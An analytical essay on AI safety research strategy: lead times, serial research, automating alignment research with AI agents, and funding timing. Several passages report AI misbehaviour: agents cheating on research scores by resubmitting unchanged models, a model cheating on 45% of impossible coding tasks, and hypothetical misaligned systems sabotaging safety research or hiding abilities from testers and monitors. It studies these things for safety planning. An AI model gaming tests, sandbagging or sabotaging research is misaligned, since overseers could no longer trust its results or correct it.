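Evaluations usually produce useful results soonest. A team can often write a test in a few months, and a company can run it on its next model. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind first decides what score would suggest that a model could help cause severe harm. If a model scores well below that, the company can argue that the model needs no special precautions. This argument works only while models are too weak to do such harm, and Shah and colleagues warn that it may soon stop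 applying to misaligned models. It also assumes that the company has thought of the right dangers and that models don't hide what they can do. Once models pass a test, its questions are of little use, but the team that wrote them can write harder ones.

Safety training can also reach users quickly, because companies already train every new model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Eventually it must produce a model that behaves as intended even in situations not covered in training. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a survey based on about two hours of work per entry, lists the approach's assumptions, including that language models learn roughly human concepts and that training for wanted behaviour also removes unwanted behaviour. If the second assumption is false, training could produce a model that behaves well only when somebody is checking.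 Safety training would still make it harder for criminals to get help from the model, but it would offer little protection against the model itself.

To supervise more capable AI systems, people need trustworthy judgements of work that no human could check alone. DeepMind aims for judgements as good as a supervisor would make if they understood all the AI's reasons for an answer and had unlimited time to reflect. In one proposal, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers while a person judges. For this to work, the model must be able to explain subtle flaws in terms the judge can follow, and people must judge simple questions without systematic bias. A partial version that catches some mistakes would be useful, but nobody knows when the full version will work. The research should remain useful through many changes in AI design, because any system that learns from feedback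 needs that feedback to be reliable.

Ideally, interpretability would let a developer look inside a model to find out whether it is deceiving its testers. Shah and colleagues considered the field too immature for this and in need of more basic science. Simpler uses arrive earlier; for example, a company can use a model's internal activity to flag attempts at misuse without understanding the whole model. Methods that depend on the layout of today's networks may fail on a different design, though researchers would keep what they had learned about testing explanations.

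Security has to stop thieves from copying a model, because anyone who steals it can remove its safeguards. A company can restrict access within months, but it takes longer to rebuild its software so that staff can work on a model without being able to copy it. This protection matters most if dangerous abilities exist only in a few large models. It could matter less if people learned to build a dangerous system from many simple parts that are each easy to reproduce.

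Mathematical theory has the longest and least certain lead time. It must produce concepts or proofs that engineers can apply to a real system, but it could offer firmer guarantees than testing. Much of it assumes that advanced AI will be an agent that pursues goals, however it is built. If future systems don't fit that description well, only clearer ideas about goals and deception may carry over.

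The times in this table are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Direction | What it must produce | Earliest use | Main assumption about future AI | What remains if the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | A warning that a model has become dangerous | Months | Developers foresee the danger, and models don't hide their abilities | Staff and software for writing new tests |
| Safety training | A model that behaves as intended everywhere | Months for each improvement | Good behaviour in training reflects good goals | Protection against misuse by people |
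| Security | Models that thieves cannot copy | Months to several years | Dangerous abilities exist only in a few large models | General computer security |
| Supervision of more capable systems | Reliable judgements of work that people can't check | A year or two for partial versions, unknown for the rest | AI learns from feedback and can explain flaws to people | Tools for checking ordinary work |
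| Interpretability | A way to see what a model is really doing | Now for simple monitoring, perhaps five years or more for detecting deception | Future models work inside much as today's do | Methods for testing explanations |
| Theory | Concepts or proofs that engineers can apply | Ten years or more | Advanced AI fits the theory's definition of an agent | Clearer concepts |

Researchers in another line of work assume that safety training may fail. They study how developers could get useful work from models that might be misaligned while limiting the harm those models could do. This work can start with existing models, but it would probably give little protection against AI far beyond human level.

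### Google DeepMind's plan for an uncertain deadline

The DeepMind paper is unusually explicit about why a company would favour some of these directions over others. Shah and colleagues find it plausible, though highly uncertain, that by 2030 AI will match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They therefore want an "anytime" approach, made up of measures the company could put in place quickly whenever needed. So they prefer methods that fit how companies already build models, and they accept the flaws in these methods because sounder theoretical guarantees may not be ready in time.

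The plan also assumes that AI will keep coming from the current approach, in which developers add computing power and data and improve algorithms. The argument for this covers only about the next five years. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown roughly fourfold each year, and the most detailed study the paper cites found that a run 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's would be technically feasible by 2030. Companies have also spent heavily on equipment and skills that suit the current approach, which makes it harder for a rival approach to catch up. But rising costs give companies a reason to look for a cheaper one.

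This assumption could fail in two ways. Progress could stall before AI becomes dangerous, in which case much of the research would lose its relevance, but the danger would shrink as well. Or a new approach could replace the current one, and the company would have to rethink many of its plans. The plan is therefore weakest if timelines are long because AI development has moved to a new approach.

Shah and colleagues also assume that AI's abilities won't jump suddenly if the resources behind them grow smoothly, which lets them postpone some problems until there is more evidence. One is goal drift, in which a system develops new concepts while in use and its goals change as a result. They postponed it partly because models were poor at learning new skills on the spot, citing ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. Later models already solve most of the original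 puzzles, which makes this reason for waiting much weaker, though it doesn't show that models' goals will drift.

The preference for quick measures is strong, but a method that is easy to install may not be ready to use. Companies already use safety training and monitoring, while supervision of superhuman systems and most uses of interpretability are still research problems, so a company that had to act tomorrow could carry out only part of the plan.

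The paper leaves out theory about agents, the science of how neural networks learn, and mathematical proofs about AI software, though it describes all three as worth funding. Leaving them out is sensible for a company that has to make its next model safe. Krakovna, a co-author, argued in 2017 for spreading work across different assumptions, and the field can still do that when one company relies on a single set. But if every company reasons the same way, the slower work will depend on foundations, universities and governments.

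### From first paper to working model

Learning from human feedback is the clearest case of safety research reaching products. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, cites a 2008 paper about TAMER, a system that learned from a person's ratings of its behaviour. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues published a version that taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, and by 2019 researchers had applied the method to language models.

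*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (March 2022) describes how OpenAI used the method on GPT-3. The company first trained the model on examples of good answers. It then asked people to compare the model's answers, and trained a second model to predict which ones they would prefer. Finally, it trained the first model to produce answers that the second rated highly. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same approach. Later variants came into use faster. In December 2022 Anthropic published a version in which an AI system makes many of the judgements, and used it to train its Claude models the following year.

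Human feedback took 14 years counting from TAMER, five from the backflip, or less than two from the release of GPT-3 in 2020. Much of the wait was for a language model good enough to make the method worth using. Christiano later defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). A commenter on the essay said that most of the follow-up research hadn't worked well on GPT-3. Starting early helps less when a method needs a more capable model to work.

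Interpretability has taken longer. In 2017 Chris Olah and colleagues showed how to generate the image that most strongly activates a chosen part of an image-recognition network, which is a clue to what that part detects. Anthropic first included interpretability tests in its safety assessment of a new model in September 2025, with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Progress has also been uneven. In a 2025 paper listed by Arb Research, DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results on practical tasks from sparse autoencoders, a popular method for splitting a model's internal activity into separate features. The team then gave the method a lower priority. Supervision by debate between models has been slow too. OpenAI researchers proposed it in 2018, and in 2025 others were still publishing new rules for the debates and a sketch of how debate might support a claim that a system is safe.

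A change in how developers build AI can also make earlier research less applicable. Around 2015, many theorists worried about a system that would search for whichever action scored highest on a fixed goal, since an extreme action could score well and still be disastrous. Jessica Taylor proposed a design called the quantilizer, which would start from the actions a person might plausibly take and choose at random among the better ones. But the language models that developers later built acquire most of their abilities by predicting human writing, so there was no explicit goal-maximiser to replace with a quantilizer. The idea of limiting optimisation persisted. Training with human feedback normally penalises a model for straying too far from its earlier behaviour, and DeepMind lists limits on optimisation among the design choices that could make AI safer. This resemblance doesn't show that Taylor's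 theory made the later methods arrive sooner.

Histories like these show that safety research can reach products within five years of a promising result, but not how often it does. People who look for examples find the successes first. A method that has not yet been used has no lead time to record, so known lead times are biased towards short ones. A fairer estimate would come from listing every safety method that researchers proposed in 2017 and counting those that developers were using by 2022 and by 2026.

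### Problems that more people cannot shorten

A larger field could shorten some lead times by dividing the work. Ten teams can test ten models at once, so studies of how models behave can mostly be done in parallel. Other research is serial because each idea depends on the one before. Ord described this serial depth in his paper for the Global Priorities Project.

The post *A note about differential technological development* argues that alignment probably needs a lot of serial work. In its simplified example, making AI safe takes 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 divide into separate five-year projects, and the other 100 form four chains of ideas that each take 25 years. Twenty people would need 50 years to finish. Forty would need 25, and so would 400, because extra people can't shorten the chains. If AI is due in 26 years, anything that brings it two years closer makes the effort fail,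 even if it also completes all 900 researcher-years of parallel work.

The evidence for such long chains comes from the history of mathematics and science. Some fields have progressed by building on subtly wrong concepts, until a new generation had learned the existing tools and could see the problem differently. If alignment needs several such changes, thousands of people working hard for the final few years won't be enough. But nobody has shown that alignment has this structure, and the figure of 25 years is only an illustration.

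Extra people can still help with serial problems by pursuing different directions. Suppose each of 20 independent directions has a 5% chance of needing only five years instead of thirty. The chance that at least one will need only five years is 64%, compared with 5% for a single direction. The field must still work on each direction for five years.

AI research may face similar limits. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers what would happen after AI systems took over research and companies could run huge numbers of simulated researchers. Moderate limits on parallel work would slow the resulting explosion of progress, and severe ones would prevent it. Either outcome would give slow safety research more time. However, AI systems could speed up research by developing better judgement about what to try. In an interview with Wiblin, Ord distinguished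 between small, steady improvements, which current models may manage, and rare creative ideas, which they have not yet shown they can produce. If alignment depends on rare ideas, many workers who can only make small improvements won't shorten the research much.

### Starting theory early or waiting to see the target

If theory consists of long chains of ideas, there is a strong case for starting it early, and companies with a product to release have little reason to pay for research that takes decades. Theory also depends less on the current approach to building AI than most other safety work does.

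Researchers who begin with a picture of superintelligence have no such system to test their ideas on, so they can work for years without learning that the picture is wrong. The quantilizer illustrates this risk, which is a case of what Ord calls nearsightedness.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a theoretical programme takes ten years. On a forecast close to Ord's, it might have a 55% chance of finishing before AI arrives if it starts now, and a 40% chance if it starts in five years. If it starts now, it has a 20% chance of being about the right kind of system, so its chance of being both relevant and in time is 0.20 × 0.55 = 11%. Waiting is better only if watching AI develop for five more years would raise the chance of studying the right kind of system from 20% to about 28% or more, since 0.28 × 0.40 is also about 11%.

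Anyone who expects the next five years to reveal a lot about the form of advanced AI has reason to delay theoretical work, while anyone who thinks good theory can be general enough not to depend on that form should start now. The field can't stop entirely for five years, though, because it might have no experienced theorists left to restart the work. This favours keeping at least a small group working on theory, with enough contact with current AI to notice when the group's assumptions have become unlikely.

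### Whether urgent work carries over better

Greenblatt expects work for short timelines to remain fairly useful if timelines turn out to be long, and thinks work for long timelines tends to carry over less well to short ones. This is partly because a method finished by 2028 will still be available in 2045, while a theory due in 2040 would come too late if AI arrives in 2028. Taylor and MacAskill point out in their Forethought note that urgent research also builds a community that can move on to other problems if AI takes longer.

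Whether a finished method is still useful in 2045 depends largely on why AI took so long. Most methods would carry over if shortages of chips, energy or data slowed the current approach, since the systems of 2045 might then be larger but similar to today's, whereas many would be lost if a new approach replaced language models. In his Forethought essay, Ord observes that large language models did not exist nine years ago and thinks AI's core technologies could change as much again by 2035. He advises people who take long timelines seriously to be less enthusiastic about approaches that depend on the details of today's world.

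How much carry-over urgent work needs depends on the probability of an early arrival, p. Suppose that two projects cost the same. The urgent one is worth 1 if AI arrives early and c if it arrives late, while the slow one is worth 0 if AI arrives early and 1 if it arrives late. The urgent project has the higher expected value if p + (1 − p)c is greater than 1 − p, which gives:

c > (1 − 2p) / (1 − p)

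With Ord's 20% chance of arrival within five years, the urgent project is better only if it would keep more than 75% of its value after a late arrival. With a 30% chance, the threshold is 57%. At Greenblatt's even odds, any carry-over is enough. Greenblatt's forecast therefore justifies urgent work without his claim about carry-over. Someone who accepts Ord's forecast needs a strong version of that claim, unless they also think the urgent work has more leverage.

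Readers can easily overestimate c, because it should count only the difference the original work makes. A test written in 2027 may still be in use in 2045, but other researchers could have written something similar by then. By this measure, many urgent projects carry over less well than they seem to, and their most lasting benefit may be the experience researchers gain from them.

Greenblatt also expects urgent work to do little damage if AI arrives late. One reader disagreed, arguing that companies such as Anthropic use the possibility of an early arrival to justify building the most advanced AI themselves. The objection is mainly about AI companies, but it also applies to safety research that makes AI more useful.

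### Safety research that speeds up AI

Training models on human feedback is the standard example of this side effect. OpenAI's researchers wanted models to do what their users intend, which also makes them better products. Critics argue that by making chatbots useful, the research attracted investment and left less time to make AI safe.

In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one participant tried to estimate how much ChatGPT's release sped up the arrival of AGI. If ChatGPT added $10 billion to a total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion, it raised the total by 2% to 5%, which might have brought AGI one or two weeks closer. Allowing for other effects, the participant guessed that the release brought AGI one to four weeks closer. These are rough guesses about the effect of a product release, for which the underlying research is only partly responsible.

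Bringing AI forward by even a few weeks reduces what safety research can achieve. If the accumulated total of safety work is growing by 10% to 25% a year, losing the last four weeks before AI arrives shrinks that total by 0.7% to 1.7%, which is 7 to 17 researcher-years in a field that would otherwise have completed 1,000. For a serial project, the danger is that AI arrives just before the work is finished. If AI has a 4% chance of arriving in the year when a theory is due, bringing AI forward by four weeks lowers the chance of finishing in time by about 0.3 percentage points. One useful safety method could easily outweigh either loss, but many small accelerations of AI would add up.

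Christiano still defends his work on human feedback from 2017 to 2020. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he argues that the simplest plausible strategies for alignment involve human judgement, which made the method a natural place to start. He doesn't think every advance in human feedback advances alignment. He also considered the method commercially unimportant, because training models to imitate good examples works nearly as well. Another participant in the discussion thought others would probably have developed human feedback without the safety researchers.

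*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by the AI safety company Conjecture, rejects the argument that advancing AI does little harm if others would soon do the same. It also rejects the idea that researchers should draw out everything existing systems can do so that hidden abilities won't surprise people later. Conjecture thinks both arguments underestimate the harm, and that an argument for advancing AI needs to be more than plausible.

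If another team would have developed training with human feedback six months later, the original researchers brought both its commercial effects and its safety benefits forward by only six months. Anyone who counts the harm as smaller for this reason should also count the benefit as smaller.

A broader defence is that research is good overall if it advances alignment more than it advances AI. People who think serial work is the bottleneck reject this, because such research gives up irreplaceable time in exchange for parallel work that a larger field could do later. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* cared less about when AGI arrives than about the length of the period between understanding roughly how to build it and reaching strong superintelligence, and guessed that each doubling of that period could be worth 0.5% to 1% of the value of the future. The period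 might be longer if developers keep their systems close to the limit of what is possible, in which case some acceleration today could give researchers more time when they most need it.

Funders can avoid part of the conflict by asking whether a method improves safety more than general progress would have anyway. More accurate image-recognition systems also tend to be better at noticing unfamiliar inputs, so a new method for noticing them should do better than the system's accuracy alone would predict. Work on resisting deliberately misleading inputs usually passes this test, because it rarely makes systems more accurate. Training on human feedback is harder to separate from general progress. People prefer answers from smarter models, so a model that learns their preferences is likely to become more capable as well as better behaved.

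## Whether AI systems will do much of the later research

Most of the calculations so far assume that people will do the safety research of the 2030s, but AI systems may do much of it. A year spent now on a problem that AI could solve easily in 2029 would then lose most of its value. Work that lets people trust AI systems to do research, give them good problems and pay for their computing power would become more valuable. The automation of AI research is also the event that Greenblatt and AI Futures Project try to forecast, so the extra research labour and the danger from AI could arrive within months of each other.

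The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the plan to rely on AI labour in two essays from 2025. *AI for AI safety* argues for using the most advanced AI to make society better able to handle such systems, and *Can we safely automate alignment research?* examines how the most important part of that plan could fail.

### A year of human work beside AI labour

The logarithmic model can show roughly how much AI labour would change. In the earlier example, making AI safe takes somewhere between 100 and 100,000 researcher-years, and people complete 1,000 before the deadline. Suppose that AI systems multiply the total by ten, to 10,000. If people can check the AI's results, all of this work counts. If they can't, they don't know which results to use, and only the 1,000 human researcher-years count. With q as the chance that people can check the results, one more human researcher-year now raises the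 chance of success, in parts per million, by:

(1 − q) × 145 + q × 14.5

| Chance that people can check the AI's results (q) | Value of one more human researcher-year on the problem, per million | Researcher-years worth spending to raise q by one point |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 145 | 23 |
| 25% | 112 | 30 |
| 50% | 80 | 42 |
| 75% | 47 | 71 |
| 90% | 28 | 121 |
| 100% | 14.5 | |

The last column compares direct work with work on checking. Usable AI labour raises the chance of success from 33% to 67%, so each percentage point of q adds a third of a point to the chance of success. At even odds, a team that needed 42 researcher-years to raise q by one point would do about as much good as by working on the problem directly, and a team that needed only 10 would do four times as much.

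Even with a 75% chance that people can check the AI's results, a year of direct work by a human researcher is worth a third of what it would be without AI labour. If the chance is 50%, 91% of that year's value comes from the case in which people can't check the results. A funder who pays for direct work should therefore prefer problems on which AI's answers would be hardest to trust.

### The case for planning around AI labour

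Carlsmith compares two routes to a safe superintelligence. People could find the whole solution themselves, or they could first build AI that safely does every mental task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He calls such a system an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). Building one should be no harder than building a safe superintelligence, so anyone who thinks people could succeed by the first route should think they could also succeed by the second. The second might also work even if the first fails.

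The argument is most persuasive for short timelines. If AI speeds up its own development while safety research depends on human researchers, who are slow and scarce, the researchers will probably run out of time unless the problem needs little work or somebody slows AI development. Carlsmith also expects that any AI capable of seizing control could do expert alignment research, so somebody would probably have such a system for at least a while before losing control of it.

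How much of the later research AI systems will do depends heavily on how people judge that research. In some research, such as much of the work that makes AI more capable, success means that a number goes up. What Carlsmith calls "normal science" produces experiments and proofs, which people can judge by well-established standards. In "conceptual" research, such as philosophy or futurism, people can only think about whether an argument is right, and they have a much worse record of reaching agreement. Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research is normal science, which AI could take over first. AI systems could then do a huge amount of work on ways to check the conceptual research, for example by testing methods of supervision or studying whether a model that behaves well on tasks people can check also behaves well on others.

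Safety researchers would have help with some of the problems of checking AI's work, because companies that want AI to do other kinds of science will also need to know whether its results are good, and will pay to find out. People could also keep control under this plan by reviewing the research as it appeared and stepping in only when they found a problem.

### Ten failures that tests can measure

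Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested the empirical half of this plan on a small scale in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Two of the three worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. Their AI researchers were agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small, publicly available models, including deception, revealing private information and sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief).

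For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training the model on one processor, and received a score based on three to five tests. Agents could not copy answers from a stronger model. A separate program rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

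For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents had only one test to improve on, their methods didn't generalise, so the results depended on people having already built several good tests for each failure.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who averaged 2.5 years' experience and could each spend up to eight hours. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the best AI method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was uneven, because people could not test and revise their ideas, while the AI's result was the best of about 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison either. The difference in cost is harder to dismiss: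 an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while each researcher received $150 an hour. Starting from a human idea did not improve the agents' results, based on 30 runs with such ideas and 30 without.

In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is the closest the study comes to one AI aligning its successor. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only those ten failures.

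The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged model in case it scored higher by chance. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating, but they note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The agents also used similar methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own corrected answers. A hundred attempts by copies of one model may therefore be equivalent to far fewer than a hundred independent attempts.

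The study covers only problems that have a test. It also doesn't show whether the improvements would survive further training on other tasks. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only when a model works for days at a time, and an agent can't make hundreds of attempts if it needs days to learn whether each one worked.

### Two open-ended research questions

Open-ended research has no score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do it, using the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a table of data differs from what a model learned to expect. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for AI model use and a separate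 hardware budget to produce its own paper. One of the original paper's authors then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty rented machines, but showed poor judgement. In the personas project, the agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods but settled on one after five hours. Both agents tested ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave them up too soon, and presented the failures as findings. Both also left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped.

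AI reviewers pointed out many of the same flaws that the human experts did, and the agents usually responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. This could mean AI is already better at judging research than at doing it, which would help with checking research. But both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly all the failures, and Kirgis and colleagues planned to test more papers with newer models. Their study is better evidence than Chen's about research without a score, but both of its questions came from ordinary machine learning, where an expert can tell good work from bad. Neither study tested conceptual safety research, where experts may be wrong about what counts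 as success.

### The companies' own figures

In September, OpenAI and Anthropic each published figures on how far they had automated their own research. The figures are self-reported and cover AI research in general, of which safety is a small part.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that the company has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. This measures how long the agents ran, not how many researchers they could replace. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March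 2028.

Anthropic's figure is that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. As Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that the company measured. Anthropic devised the index itself and based it on Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

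These accounts fit the two experiments fairly well. Agents do a fast-growing share of well-defined work, while people still choose the problems and decide which results to pursue. In June, Anthropic acknowledged in *When AI builds itself* that Claude still had large gaps in judgement when choosing goals. The growth from 1% to 26% in six months is a reason not to assume those gaps will last, but the index doesn't show how quickly judgement is improving.

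### When people can't check the answer

The most serious objection to the plan applies even if the AI isn't hostile. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), considers a sequence in which each generation of AI helps people decide whether the next is safe. At every step, somebody has to combine all the research into a single estimate of the chance that the new system is secretly pursuing its own goals.

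Nobody can directly measure whether an AI system is safe, because that would mean giving it a chance to do serious harm and watching what it did. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much each one reveals and how far the different pieces of evidence depend on one another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and that ten papers each double the odds that it is safe. If the papers are independent, the chance of danger falls to 0.1%. If they all depend on one assumption and together provide only as much evidence as a single paper, the chance is 33%. Treating dependent papers as independent could therefore lead to a disastrously wrong conclusion, even if every paper is correct within its scope.

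Human research contains such errors too. Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be harder to find in research done by AI, partly because developers train AI to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain are the ones people tend to miss. An AI might also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. Copies of one model are likely to share their errors, and they can produce more research than anyone has time to read. Later experiments usually expose mistakes in physics, but a company might release a dangerous AI system before anyone noticed a mistake in the safety research.

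In the earlier calculation, AI work that nobody could check was useless but harmless. If false results instead make people overconfident, they lower the chance of success. With a 25% chance that people can check the work, relying on AI labour would do harm overall if false results lowered the chance of success by more than about 11 percentage points whenever checking failed. With a 50% chance, the threshold would be 33 points. Planning around AI labour is therefore much riskier for someone who doubts that people can check it, especially if companies would use the results to justify moving faster.

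Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train AI for work that people can't judge well. Developers could train it on similar tasks that people can judge and hope the skill carries over, but they would need a way to tell whether it had. Or they could break a hard judgement into easier ones, as in debate between models. Bowkis and colleagues, including Geoffrey Irving, who helped propose debate, think existing methods of this kind don't handle correlated evidence well. Both approaches need research before AI takes over most of the work, since errors in the first generation of these systems could affect every later one.

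### Too little time, or the wrong researchers

Even if AI systems can be trusted to do safety research, they might not have long to do it. A reader who commented on *Can we safely automate alignment research* argued that capabilities research may always be easier to automate than safety research, because developers can judge it by revenue and other objective measures, and can try again after failures. In that case, AI would speed up its own development before it could do much conceptual safety research. METR made a related point in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assessed an Anthropic risk report. METR thought the report had overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it.

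In the example above, AI systems that did 5,000 researcher-years of work a year would need almost 22 months to raise the total to 10,000. In six months they would raise it only to 3,500, and with q at 50%, raising q by a point would then be worth only about 19 researcher-years instead of 42. A short period therefore makes preparation for AI labour less valuable and direct human work more valuable. Carlsmith considers a lack of time one of the most serious dangers, and thinks restraint in developing AI is essential to the plan. In the same week that OpenAI published its figures, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026).

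AI systems that do safety research might also have goals of their own. A misaligned system could sabotage the research or hold back its best ideas, and it might do so only in areas where nobody would notice. Carlsmith hopes that such systems won't arise, or that developers will catch them if they do. Otherwise, developers would have to get good research out of systems that are working against them. He finds this option frightening, and it would require people to judge the research on its merits alone.

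Models already misbehave when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks. Cheating on a test is very different from a long-term plan to undermine safety research, but it makes the results less reliable. People can also inspect only a tiny part of what agents do. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August. Its automated monitoring flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and people saw about 50 of them.

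### Which work gains and which loses

New training methods for familiar, measurable failures lose the most value if AI systems will do much of the later research. In Chen's study, five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $1,000 in model fees, so a two-year grant to reduce sycophancy on public tests already looks hard to justify. But the tests become more valuable, because the agents can improve only what somebody has learned to measure. Chen and colleagues suggest building tools that turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test.

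Research on supervising more capable systems and on interpretability becomes more valuable if it helps people check AI research. Work on limiting the harm that misaligned models can do also becomes more valuable. These directions have to produce something usable before AI takes over most of the research, which favours partial methods that work within a few years. Theory is a harder case because AI could eventually do it far faster than people, but mistakes in it are among the hardest to catch. That is a further reason to keep a small group of human theorists, both in case AI research fails and because people will need experts who can judge the theory that AI produces.

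The same applies to doctoral programmes. Carlsmith points out that alignment is a young field with few examples of excellent work and few experts who can give feedback to AI systems. A student who begins useful research in 2031 may spend more time judging experiments than running them. Graduates of programmes that teach only how to run experiments could find themselves competing with AI agents that cost a few dollars an hour.

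Computing power could matter more than any of these. During one week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part that AI systems drove. Anthropic warns that computing power is an imperfect measure of effort, but the amount available would limit how much research AI could do. In the example, with q at 50%, doubling the AI labour from 9,000 to 18,000 researcher-years would raise the chance of success by 4.6 percentage points. People working directly on the problem would need more than 700 extra researcher-years to achieve the same gain.

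A company that slows down its main project won't necessarily give the freed computing power to its safety teams. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, about 85% of the computing power Astra lost went to training and experiments on other models. Someone has to secure a share for safety research in advance, through company commitments, regulation or outside funding. Taylor and MacAskill's advice to funders already allowed for paying for AI systems to do research on a large scale, and a foundation that wants to do this must still have the money when those systems become useful.

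## How fast funders should spend

Money spent now can help whenever transformative AI arrives, while money saved to buy AI research labour in 2029 will do nothing for safety if transformative AI arrives in 2028. Waiting lets funders earn investment returns and learn more about what works, but this helps only if there is still time to spend the money.

### What a dollar gains and loses by waiting

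The simplest argument for waiting is that invested money grows. American shares have historically returned about 8.5% a year (Cook and Corlouer, 2022, *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*), and at that rate a fund more than doubles in a decade. Earlier writers on "patient philanthropy" concluded that donors who hardly discount the future should invest now and spend more later. Waiting also gives funders time to learn. Forethought lists better strategic understanding as a benefit of long timelines, and funders can act on it only if they still have money.

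The essay *we need unhobbled donors* (2026) argues that funders should spend quickly because new researchers need time to get their bearings before they do useful work and new organisations need years to earn trust. Money that arrives in 2028 can't make up for that lost time. The essay also argues that giving too early does little harm compared with giving too late, though its author is less confident about the size of these effects than about their direction. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) similarly explains that the grantmaker is speeding up because organisations need time to hire and plan, which makes money today worth more to them than money in two years.

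A simple test puts the two sides together. If invested money earns r a year, and h is the chance that AI arrives during the year, then a dollar kept for a year does more good on average than a dollar spent now when:

(1 + r) × (1 − h) > 1

With a return of 8.5%, waiting is better only if h is below about 7.8%. Ord's 20% chance of arrival within five years is roughly 4.4% a year, which favours waiting. Greenblatt's 25% chance within two and a half years is about 11% a year, which favours spending. But if a year of learning also made each dollar 5% more effective, the threshold would rise to about 12%, and waiting would be better even on Greenblatt's forecast. The test assumes that a dollar buys the same amount of research regardless of how much else is being spent, which isn't a safe assumption for a whole field.

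### Cook and Corlouer's model

Cook and Corlouer imagine a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety and decides each year how much to spend on research and how much on influence. Research covers technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. Influence is the control that the safety community has over how AI is developed, whether through personal connections at the companies or through legislation. Three equations describe how money (M), research (R) and influence (I) change over time. With the central guesses filled in, they are:

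M′ = rM − a − b

R′ = a^0.3 − 0.03R

I′ = c × b^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

Here a and b are the yearly spending on research and on influence, in millions of dollars. The funder starts with $4 billion. Unspent money grows by 20% a year at first, roughly the recent growth rate of the effective altruism movement's wealth, and the rate falls towards 8.5% over about ten years.

The exponents 0.3 and 0.2 mean that each year's spending has diminishing returns. Doubling the research budget for a year raises that year's progress by only 23%, so spreading $100 million over two years yields about 1.6 times as much research as spending it all in one. A fund that earned 8.5% a year for ten years and then spent everything in a single year would have 2.3 times as much money, but would get only 28% more research than if it had spent everything in the first year. This is a strong reason for funders to start early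 and spread their spending over many years.

Both stocks also decay. Research loses about 3% of its value a year as it becomes outdated. Influence has a half-life of only 2.8 years, because the companies where the community has contacts may lose their lead. Influence also gets more expensive as other groups compete for developers' attention, with c shrinking until a dollar buys a fiftieth of the influence it bought in 2015.

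Research and influence combine into a single measure of preparedness, S:

S = (γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

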